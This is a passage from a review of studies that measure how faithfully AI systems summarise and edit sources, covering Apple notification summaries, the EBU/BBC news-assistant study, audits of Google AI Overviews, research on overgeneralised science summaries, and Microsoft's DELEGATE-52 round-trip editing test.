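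Police said Mangione had shot Thompson, so the alert had the right name and the right kind of event but the wrong victim. Another summary turned a New York Times headline about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, into "Netanyahu arrested". Willison (2024), who passed on that example, understood that the summaries came from a small Apple model of about three billion parameters running on the phone. He concluded that it was irresponsible to let a language model summarise headlines without human review.

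Headlines are also hard to shorten. An editor has already removed every unnecessary word, so a further cut is likely to change the meaning. For example, if a summary drops "warrant" from "arrest warrant", it reports an arrest that never happened instead of a court's order.

heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* describes two more false alerts, one about the winner of the world darts championship and one about a tennis player who had supposedly come out as gay. Apple told the BBC that it was improving the feature with the help of users' feedback and that nobody had to use it. It also promised clarification.

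In January 2025 Apple turned off the summaries for news and entertainment apps. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that Apple began showing summaries for other apps in italics and added a warning in the settings that the feature was still a test version and might produce errors.

The news summaries returned later that year with iOS 26, as an option users choose when they set up the phone. A red warning on the set-up screen reads: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*, users can also report a bad summary to Apple. Like the notice in Xerox's copier settings, the warning appears when people choose a setting, not when they read the result. The italics appear on every summary, whether it is correct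 or false.

About a month after iOS 26 came out, 9to5Mac had seen no reports of new errors (*iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*). This is only weak evidence that the summaries have improved, because the false alerts that drew attention were mostly about famous people, and a false summary of a minor story could easily go unreported. None of these articles gives an error rate.

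The best measurements come from an audit of the underlying model, AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the auditors used Apple's interface for app developers, which let them control the source texts. In 900 texts, they described a social situation and deliberately left something open. The model filled the gap with an invented association 15 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent of those inventions followed a stereotype. In another set of 70,000 texts, it was unclear which profession a pronoun referred to. The model picked one in 77 per cent of the summaries, and 67 per cent of those choices matched gender stereotypes.

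This is close to what HiFiC does with a lawn, since the invented details tend to be the ones that training made likely. Earlier tests with true and counterfactual facts found little sign of this tendency, but their inputs gave every fact the model had to restate. Real notifications are often ambiguous because they are short, though probably less often than texts researchers wrote to be ambiguous.

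AI Forensics also found a bias in which details the model kept. Across 200 generated news stories, the model's summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53 per cent of the time for white characters, 64 per cent for Black characters and more than 80 per cent for Hispanic or Asian characters. Each mention could be faithful to its story, so someone checking each summary separately for false statements would not notice the pattern.

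Apple has since changed the models again. In *Apple Intelligence finally got smart*, a July post on the blog of a company that sells notification software, Lane (2026) expected iOS 27 to bring much better on-device models to the summaries. Apple released that year's major software updates on 14 September. The false alerts of 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how often the current version fails, and the 2026 audit may also be out of date.

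### The broadcasters' study of AI assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest international studies of how chatbots handle news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Every broadcaster used the same 30 questions from real searches, including "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the block for the test.

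271 journalists assessed 2,709 answers to these questions and 353 answers to extra local ones. They rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and added opinion. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

In the study, 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant issue. But the study tested answers to questions, not summaries of a given article, and many of the faults did not involve misreporting a source. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, and included giving no source or linking to an irrelevant page. Accuracy problems affected 20 per cent of answers, and missing context affected 14 per cent.

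| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant quotation issue, among answers with quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% |

Gemini's sourcing problems raised the overall rate considerably. About 34 per cent of answers from the other three assistants combined had a significant issue. All four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, between 18 and 22 per cent.

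Some of the inaccurate answers were faithful to an outdated page. One Copilot answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way and cited an article from 2006. A better summariser would not have prevented this error, because the fault was in choosing a page almost 20 years old. A few weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants named him as the current Pope in at least one test, including Copilot in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

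Other answers misreported pages that were correct. Gemini wrote that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned selling and supplying them. It also described American tariffs on Canada and Mexico as applying to goods "including fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited presented the tariffs as a punishment for not acting against fentanyl trafficking. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was in progress. The BBC's assessor called ChatGPT's account unfair to the police. All three answers read well and include the right people and subjects, but misstate how they relate to one another.

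About 2,200 of the study's answers used material from the broadcaster that assessed them. In 288 of those, or 13 per cent, the journalists found a significant inaccuracy in how the assistant had reproduced that material. This is a rough estimate of how often summaries were unfaithful, and a much closer one than the 45 per cent figure, although it leaves out minor errors and misreporting of pages from other sources.

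### Altered quotations

A quotation in a news answer, like a digit in a scan, is correct only if it matches the original. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12 per cent had a significant problem with at least one.

In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader on "drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000 without "compensation". In the BBC article it cited, she spoke of "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000 with "no mitigation". The sum was right and the meaning similar, so the sentence would have passed as a paraphrase, but the quotation marks made it false. Chiang's distinction between acceptable rewording and unacceptable fabrication does not hold here, since rewording a quotation is a way of fabricating one.

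Another altered quotation came from the European Parliament, which had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity's version said they "remain unmet", which turns a statement about the rules into a judgement on Turkey. ChatGPT kept a Ukrainian minister's words about a minerals deal but attributed them to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the cited page named the right speaker. A model's prior could explain the swap, because Zelensky is far more famous than the minister, but one example can't establish the cause. The BBC could find no source for two of the three quotations in the Birmingham answer, either in the cited articles or elsewhere.

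### Whether the assistants improved

The BBC had run a smaller study on its own in December 2024, and only the BBC's answers can be compared across the two rounds. The share with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent of 362 answers to 37 per cent of 237, which is unlikely to be chance. The fall may understate the progress, because the first round used paid versions of several assistants and the second used free ones. But the second round had fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants tend to handle badly, because the broadcasters had to choose their questions further in advance.

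Accuracy improved least, with significant issues falling from 31 to 25 per cent. With samples this small, that difference could be chance. Gemini accounted for much of the drop, falling from 46 to 25 per cent, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. Presentation improved more clearly. Failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12 to 3 per cent, and missing context fell from 22 to 13 per cent.

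The assessors worked for the publishers whose material the assistants were using, so they were well placed to recognise a distorted story but were not neutral. Broadcasters worry that AI answers will take their audiences and damage their reputations, and the EBU used the results to call for regulation. The study had some safeguards. The journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer, and project teams checked that there was evidence for each significant issue. The study's description of its method gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed about the same answer, so it is hard to tell how much the choice between "some issues" and "significant issues" depended on who was judging.

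The study tested ChatGPT running GPT-4o and Gemini running 2.5 Flash. Both models are now old, so the 2025 figure of 45 per cent should not be taken as the error rate of current assistants. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but there is no sign of a second international round in 2026. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45 per cent figure, alongside a new survey in which 10 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news.

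### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are short answers that appear above the ordinary search results, with links to web pages. A version of Google's Gemini model writes them, and Google reports that more than two billion people see them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared thousands of these overviews with the pages they cite.

Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, the researchers collected the searches that were trending in the United States. Their software entered each one into Google in a fresh browser, expanded any AI overview that appeared, and saved its text and links. It then downloaded the cited pages and removed menus and other clutter. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews. Google showed an overview for 65 per cent of searches phrased as questions and for less than 10 per cent of other searches.

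A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, did the checking in two steps. First it split each overview into single facts and rewrote each one so that it made sense on its own, for instance by replacing "she" with a name. An overview about an American football draft produced 13 such claims, among them the dates, the places and three of the four television channels. Then Grok received the numbered claims with the full text of all the cited pages and gave each claim one of five labels. Of the overviews, 7,491 could be checked in this way, which gave 98,020 claims:

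| Label in the study | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | a cited page states the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | the cited pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | the cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | a cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | no cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three add up to 11.0 per cent, which is the study's figure for unsupported claims. About 4.1 points of this are claims that conflict with a cited page, and 7.0 points are claims that Grok could not find in the text. The label "omitted" means that the claim is missing from the sources, so it marks an unsupported addition to the overview. The study did not look for information that the overviews left out.

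Xu and colleagues give an example of each type. One overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were on sale through AXS, a company none of the cited pages mentioned. In an example labelled "ambiguous", the overview gave a film's year as 2024, which matched one page but not another that gave 2023. Because the overview agreed with one of its sources in that case, the strict rate of contradiction is closer to 2.7 than 4.1 per cent.

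One claim looks like an error but counts as supported because Grok labelled it "vague". An overview said that the 2026 Oscars would end at 10.30 p.m. The only cited page with that time gave it for the 2025 ceremony, while another gave a typical length for the event. A stricter reader might say that the overview had used the 2025 time for the 2026 ceremony, much as the Xerox scanner put one room's area in another room.

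### How far to trust the 11 per cent

Xu and colleagues had two people check both Grok's extraction of claims and its labelling. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims that Grok extracted from 100 overviews were faulty, but it missed 273 facts, about one in six. If those were less reliable than the facts it extracted, the true error rate would be higher. The two people also relabelled 100 claims, 20 for each label. Their labels matched Grok's on 98, and Grok's were too favourable on the other two.

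That result is good, but the sample is small. Even if none of 20 checked claims is wrong, the true error rate for that label could be as high as about 14 per cent. The two people also read the same passages that Grok had matched to each claim, so they could not have found support on a page the software had failed to download.

Some of the 11 per cent unsupported share comes from the researchers' method. For searches about the weather, fewer than half of the claims appeared to be supported. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from a live feed, and the numbers had changed by the time the researchers' software reached the cited weather page. The software also skipped YouTube, Facebook and other social media, which made up about one in seven cited links. Xu and colleagues calculate that if those links supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would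 fall to about 5.3 per cent.

That calculation is too favourable to Google in one respect. Even if a video supports a claim, the claim still conflicts with any other cited page that contradicts it. If Google gets the benefit of the doubt only for the claims that Grok found nowhere, the share falls to about 6.7 per cent.

The results may also not hold for ordinary searches, such as those about a boiler or a tax form, because all the searches in the sample were trending and about half concerned sport. The share of claims that were supported varied by subject and was highest for health, at 95 per cent, and politics, at 94 per cent.

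Xu and colleagues compare their results with two statements by Google. The first is that the overviews are "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results". But about 30 per cent of the websites that the overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, although those sites were no less credible than the rest. The second is that overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM [large language model] experiences might", which is too vague to refute with a number. The overviews may well do better than other models with web access, because in an earlier evaluation they cite, between 50 and 90 per cent of those models' statements lacked full support. Still, one claim in nine in the overviews lacked support on the pages listed beside it, which a reader of Google's description would hardly expect.

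### The chance of a conflict in one overview

An error rate per claim can sound lower than it is, because people read whole overviews. The average overview contained 12.9 claims. If every claim had the same 4.1 per cent chance of conflicting with a cited page, independently of the others, the calculation would be:

```
one claim has no conflict:            1 − 0.041 = 0.959
none of 12.9 claims has a conflict:   0.959^12.9 ≈ 0.58
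at least one claim has a conflict:    1 − 0.58 = 0.42
```

On that assumption, 42 per cent of overviews would contain at least one conflicting claim, but the study's data contradict the assumption. The same calculation with the 11.0 per cent rate predicts that 22 per cent of overviews would have no unsupported claims, but the actual figure was 41.9 per cent. Errors cluster, so some overviews have many and others have none, and in 64 overviews no claim had support.

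The real share of clean overviews is what one would expect if each overview made about 7.4 independent claims instead of 12.9. Using 7.4 in the calculation above lowers the chance of a conflict to about 27 per cent. This rough correction assumes that conflicts cluster as much as other errors do, which the study does not report. Roughly one overview in four is therefore a better estimate than two in five, though it still includes the outdated weather figures and the cases where the sources disagreed with one another.

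Xu and colleagues note that someone who sees only the overview cannot tell when it conflicts with a page it cites. Knowing that the page is credible is little help, because overviews that cited more credible sources were not noticeably more faithful to them.

### An audit of medical answers

A second audit found a much worse result. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published to test AI systems. Google displayed an overview for 96 per cent of the questions.

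Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a model trained to judge whether a document supports a statement. It rated 47.1 per cent of the statements it could check as supported by the cited pages. HallOumi was stricter than human coders, accepting 54 per cent of a sample of 100 statements, while the coders accepted 67 per cent. After correcting for this, they estimate that 56.7 per cent of cited statements had support, with a plausible range of 45 to 69 per cent. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8 per cent of all statements.

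Health was the most faithful subject in the earlier audit, with support for 95 per cent of claims, so the subject alone cannot explain the gap. That figure came from only 74 overviews, however, and the two studies differ in other ways:

- The HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a complicated case, whereas most trending searches were only a few words long.
- Agnoli and colleagues checked a statement against the pages that Google had attached to it, while Grok could find support on any page that the overview cited.
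- Their statements were long, at about 40 words each on average. If every single fact has an 89 per cent chance of support, a statement with three facts passes only about 70 per cent of the time.

The two percentages therefore measure different things, and neither is the overall error rate of AI Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues advise against reading their figures as absolute rates.

In one of their examples, a parent asked about a child who had bumped its head, and the overview said to keep the child awake. None of the cited pages gave this familiar advice. The model may have added it from its training, much as an image codec can fill in grass with invented detail.

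Agnoli and colleagues also tested whether the answers were medically sound, which is separate from faithfulness. For each HealthBench question, doctors had listed points that a good answer should include or avoid, and GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against these lists. For 2,065 of the overviews, the list named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, and 22.2 per cent of those overviews made such a claim. One example on the lists was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Omissions accounted for 89 per cent of the accuracy points that the overviews lost.

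The overviews' faithfulness to their cited pages had practically no correlation with their accuracy, and the 320 overviews without citations were about as accurate as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest several explanations. The cited pages may be outdated or out of line with medical consensus. The model may rely more on its weights than on the pages, or it may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. The study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. If either of the last two is right, many overviews don't really summarize the pages they cite, and a mismatch is more a false citation than a copying error.

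## Summaries of scientific papers that widen the findings

A summary can correctly identify what a research paper studied and still claim more than the researchers found. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote that "dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That sentence gets the drug, disease and age group right, but it omits the dose, the placebo and the 26-week period, and presents the result of one trial as a general fact about the drug.

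In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with their sources. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full articles. The 200 abstracts came from leading medical and general science journals, such as the *Lancet* and *Nature*. The researchers tested four older models in a study that began in January 2024, and six newer ones in March 2025.

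### What counted as a generalisation

Two experts read each abstract and each summary, and coded its conclusions as "generalized" if they contained at least one of the following:

- **A generic:** a present-tense statement about a whole category, without a word such as "some" or "most". "Parental warmth is protective" is a generic.
- **A result in the present tense:** "the treatment reduces pain" instead of "the treatment reduced pain".
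- **A recommendation:** one abstract described its results as supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet for heart patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered".

They coded all other conclusions as "restricted". A third researcher, who did not know which texts were AI summaries, coded 100 of them and largely agreed.

Changes like these are harder to notice than a swapped digit. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats of a certain type than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The change from past to present tense turns a report about the people in the trial into a claim about coffee drinkers in general. A program that compared the names and numbers in the two texts would find nothing wrong. The broader claim may be true, but this trial alone doesn't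 establish it.

The summaries also broadened findings much more often than they narrowed them. When simply asked for a summary, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 out of 100 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3, while Llama 3.3 broadened 71 and narrowed 2. Misread digits can be too high or too low, so some of those errors may cancel out over many documents. Widened findings all err in the same direction, so someone who reads a lot of these summaries will come to think that research has shown more than it has.

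### Differences between models

Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had generalised conclusions. The table shows how many of the summaries had them, first with a simple request and then with one that included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies". Peters and Chin-Yee tried the second request on six of the ten models.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
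| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that six of the ten models overgeneralised significantly, all except GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models. The boundary between the groups is not sharp, since ChatGPT-4.5 is among the six and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not, yet their results differ by one summary in a hundred. ChatGPT-4.5 also does not meet the stricter significance threshold that the paper set for this analysis. But the difference between Claude 2 and Llama 3.3 is far too large to be chance.

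Newer models, including Claude models, generally did worse than older ones from the same company. ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human ratings is the cause, since raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to hedged ones, but they did not test this.

The paper reports its main results as odds ratios, which can sound larger than the change in frequency. The odds are the share of texts with a generalised conclusion divided by the share without one. The paper gives an odds ratio of 39 for Llama 3.3, but the model's summaries had generalised conclusions about four and a half times as often as the abstracts (89 per cent against 20).

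### Asking for accuracy

Asking for accuracy made five of the six models worse, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Overall, the request raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 3.3. The common statement that asking for accuracy doubles the error is true only of the odds. If half of a model's summaries had generalised conclusions before, a factor of 1.9 would raise the share to about 66 per cent. DeepSeek's share came closest to doubling.

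Peters and Chin-Yee compare this effect to the way people think of something more when they try not to, but they warn that the comparison is untested. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction was too vague, since "coffee does not increase irregular heartbeats" is not obviously an inaccuracy. Another prompt telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference.

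Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each word. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower than at 0.7, a value many people assume is close to ChatGPT's default. Most users of chatbot websites cannot change this setting.

### Comparison with summaries by experts

Journalists and press officers exaggerate research too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with human ones. They chose 100 clinical articles covered by *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts write short summaries of medical papers for other experts, and asked GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek to summarise them. The human summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles themselves. Overall, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the human ones. This ratio ranged from about 2 for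 GPT-4 Turbo, when used through its programming interface, to 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that *Journal Watch* may not represent human science writing in general, since a university press office has more reason to exaggerate. News coverage of their own study also widened its findings. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". But the comparison with experts covered only 600 of those summaries, none of them from Llama. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* opens by reporting inaccurate conclusions in "up to 73 per cent of the cases", which is the result for one model, Llama 3.3, when it was asked to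 be accurate.

### Normal style or distortion?

In the newsletter post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that the study penalises "summaries behaving like summaries". Abstracts in elite medical journals are among the most cautious texts scientists write, and *Journal Watch* is a narrow genre of its own, so almost any attempt to explain what a result means will count as an error when compared with either. The discussion sections of papers routinely generalise further than the AI summaries did. Grawitch accepts that the models drift from the wording of abstracts, but says the study cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

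A detail of the coding supports this objection. Generics are always in the present tense, so the main count depends heavily on tense. In Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown of the changes for the four older models, the number of summaries that broadened a restricted abstract equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present in every condition. The coffee and dulaglutide sentences therefore count equally, although the second loses much more.

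Peters and Chin-Yee do not seem to have replied to Grawitch, but their paper already addresses the argument. They agree that generalising is often justified and can make science easier to understand, and they did not judge whether the broader claims were true. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get the source's claims, and they add that an abstract is already a summary written by people. The differences between models also count against Grawitch's argument, because if widening the findings were simply part of summarising, Claude 2 and the *Journal Watch* experts would have done it too.

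In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of a finding changes how widely readers think it applies. They asked 432 people to rate one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine on a five-point scale, with each finding worded as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". The past tense lowered ratings only modestly, by 0.36 points compared with generics, and hedging lowered them by 0.30. These averages also include 100 sets of chatbot answers. The effect of tense was larger among psychologists and biomedical researchers than among laypeople, who thought that findings applied widely even in the past tense. Keeping the past tense in a summary may therefore do little to protect laypeople, who most need the protection.

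The same study suggests that readers may not want broad statements. When asked how best to report that a treatment had worked in a study, 64 per cent of respondents chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6 per cent chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the broader version in 52 per cent of its runs, often on the grounds that this wording was confident and direct.

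### Evidence from newer models

The 2025 study tested ten models, all now old, and did not include Google's Gemini. Nobody seems to have repeated its full coding on current models. In an informal test on a single article, Grawitch tried the three prompts with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the generalisations did not reliably appear.

The closest thing to a replication measures certainty instead of scope. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical claims and the quotations that support them, separates these two kinds of overstatement and adds a third. Scope inflation extends a finding from a subgroup to everyone, strength inflation turns "may" into "should" or a plain fact, and a causal upgrade turns a correlation into a cause. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) cites earlier examples of such errors from 2023, in which AI summaries of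 medical evidence misstated its certainty or left out which subtype of a disease it concerned.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings as if for the *New York Times*. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. People often disagree about this, but the judge's ratings matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual's did. These are the results for the largest model tested from each company:

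| Model | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 weakened findings twice as often as it strengthened them, so not every model is biased towards overstatement. The task encouraged a journalistic style, but that probably doesn't explain all the changes. By the same measure, human journalists had changed the certainty of 24 per cent of these findings, though under different conditions.

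Belem and colleagues also had five smaller models summarise, paraphrase and simplify 500 abstracts. The models raised the certainty of 11 to 23 per cent of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the worst, at 21 per cent, and Llama 3.3 was among the best, at 12 per cent. Peters and Chin-Yee had found nearly the opposite for overstated scope and recommended Claude for summarising science. That advice may not apply to newer Claude models or to other kinds of overstatement. The figures from Belem and colleagues are provisional because they have not yet checked their method for whole abstracts against human judgements.

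They also tested whether a model's prior about facts could be the cause. If it were, the model should strengthen the claims it rates as true and weaken the ones it rates as false, but they found no meaningful correlation. The prior may instead concern style, since a model trained on science journalism learns from many confident sentences about research. The cause may otherwise be training on human ratings, and the study's results don't distinguish between these two explanations.

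Their results on instructions and temperature differ from the 2025 results. Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty reduced the share of altered findings in the news task from 64 to 42 per cent. Only the instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases roughly into balance. Setting the temperature to zero made the distortion worse. Someone who wants a faithful summary should therefore tell the model which property to preserve, such as the certainty, the tense or the group studied, and still check the main conclusion against the source.

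A general request for accuracy may lead the latest GPT models to narrow a paper's claims instead of widening them. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers. Asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra softened 38 per cent of the claims and retracted 8 per cent, while GPT-4o softened 15 per cent and retracted almost none. GPT-6-astra retracted claims just as often when the request was for scientific accuracy and didn't mention reviewers. A request to polish the text led to no unsupported qualifications. Two doctoral students compared GPT-6-astra's revisions with the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. Because the study tested revisions, it does not show that GPT-6-astra would understate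 a paper it was asked to summarise.

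## Documents altered during repeated AI editing

Editing allows a stricter test than summarizing. Every summary omits and rewords material, so people can disagree about whether it is wrong for one to state a finding more broadly than its source. If someone asks a model to rearrange a document and then restore the original, any change in content is an error.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, published in April 2026 by Laban, Schnabel and Neville, describes a large test built on this idea at Microsoft Research. The test, DELEGATE-52, is named for the 52 fields its documents come from, including accounting, cookery, crystallography and music notation. The researchers tried 19 models on it.

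### The round-trip test

One of the documents is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit. The model first has to split the ledger into one file for each category of expense, then merge the files into a single ledger in date order. It receives each instruction in a new session, so it has no memory of the original ledger when it merges the files, and neither instruction indicates that the merge undoes the split.

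Some edits would lose information even if the model made no mistakes. Rearranging the sections of a report, for example, destroys their original order. For such edits, the model must also record the old order in an extra file, so that a perfect model could still restore the document.

Two such edits make a round trip. Laban and colleagues chained ten round trips, for a total of 20 edits, each made to the result of the previous one. They used real documents from the internet, between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long. They also gave the model a larger amount of related material that it did not need, such as Hack Club's expense policy, because real folders contain such files too. Most of the 310 sets of documents had fewer than ten different round trips, so the researchers repeated some.

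In the main test, the models had no tools. They received the files as text and wrote out complete new files, token by token. Each model therefore wrote out every figure in the ledger 20 times, even when an edit didn't involve that figure.

### Scoring by content

For each field, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that extracts the content of a document and compares it with the original. For a recipe, the program lists the ingredients, the steps and the tips, which count for 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the score. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g or listing the ingredients in a different order doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it a lot. If a recipe had ten ingredients that counted equally, one completely wrong ingredient would lower the score by 4 points out of 100. In a document of 10,000 characters, a character-by-character comparison would deduct only 0.01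 points for changing 200 g to 800 g, because only one character differs.

General-purpose measures of similarity were a poor substitute for the researchers' own scoring programs. Laban and colleagues compared several such measures with their programs' scores on 9,851 results. The best was GPT 5.4, asked to rate how closely two documents matched in meaning. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the researchers' scores, where 1 would mean the same ranking. The correlation fell to 0.47 for results about as long as the original, in which damage can't be detected from missing text. GPT 5.4 tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they looked so much like the originals. This comparison treats the researchers' programs as the standard. They will miss some damage too, but they are clearly better at detecting changes such as a different amount of butter in a recipe.

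### Results after 20 edits

These are the scores for six of the 19 models. A severe failure is a round trip that lowered the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
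| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The first three were the best models in the study. The average score across all 19 models was about 50 after 20 edits. One wrong quantity can lower the score more than a whole reworded sentence, so a score of 80.9 does not mean that 19 per cent of the words were wrong.

Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models still scoring at least 98 after 20 edits. Laban and colleagues consider a model that reaches this level in a field ready for delegated work there. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose.

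In a separate test of document length, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded files from the main test raised the model's score from 71.5 to 77.8.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly changed it. Missing entries account for 70 to 73 per cent of the damage done by GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 per cent for the two Claude 4.6 models. If those shares apply to the final scores, GPT 4o lost roughly 25 points to wrong content and Claude 4.6 Opus roughly 20, so nearly all of the difference between their scores comes from deletions. However, GPT 4o also had less text left to get wrong. A reader may notice that a file has become shorter, but has to check the entries to find a wrong one.

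Some errors replaced one value with another, as the Xerox scanners did, while others were invented text, arithmetic mistakes, duplicated entries or entries in the wrong order. Laban and colleagues call the errors silent, but they did not test whether people would notice them.

### Why a short trial looks reassuring

Gemini's score of 80.9 after 20 edits corresponds to a small average loss per edit. If every edit preserves the same fraction of the score, the calculation is:

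```
kept per edit:    0.809^(1/20) ≈ 0.9895
lost per edit:    1 − 0.9895 ≈ 1.05 per cent
after 2 edits:    0.9895^2 ≈ 0.979
after 20 edits:   0.9895^20 ≈ 0.81
```

Someone who tried one edit and found 99 per cent of the document intact would probably be satisfied. Gemini's actual losses came somewhat faster at first, with a score of 96.8 after two edits, and more slowly later.

Most of the damage comes from severe failures, which account for 86 per cent of Gemini's losses and more than 80 per cent of every other model's. Only 6.5 per cent of Gemini's runs had a severe failure in the first round trip, so a person who tried a single round trip would usually not see one. By the tenth round trip, 38 per cent of runs had had at least one.

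Severe failures lowered Gemini's score by an average of 19.2 points across all runs, or about 50 points across the runs that had any. Smaller losses lowered it by only another 3 points per run on average. A document would therefore most likely still be in good condition after all 20 edits, but with a substantial risk of losing about half its score.

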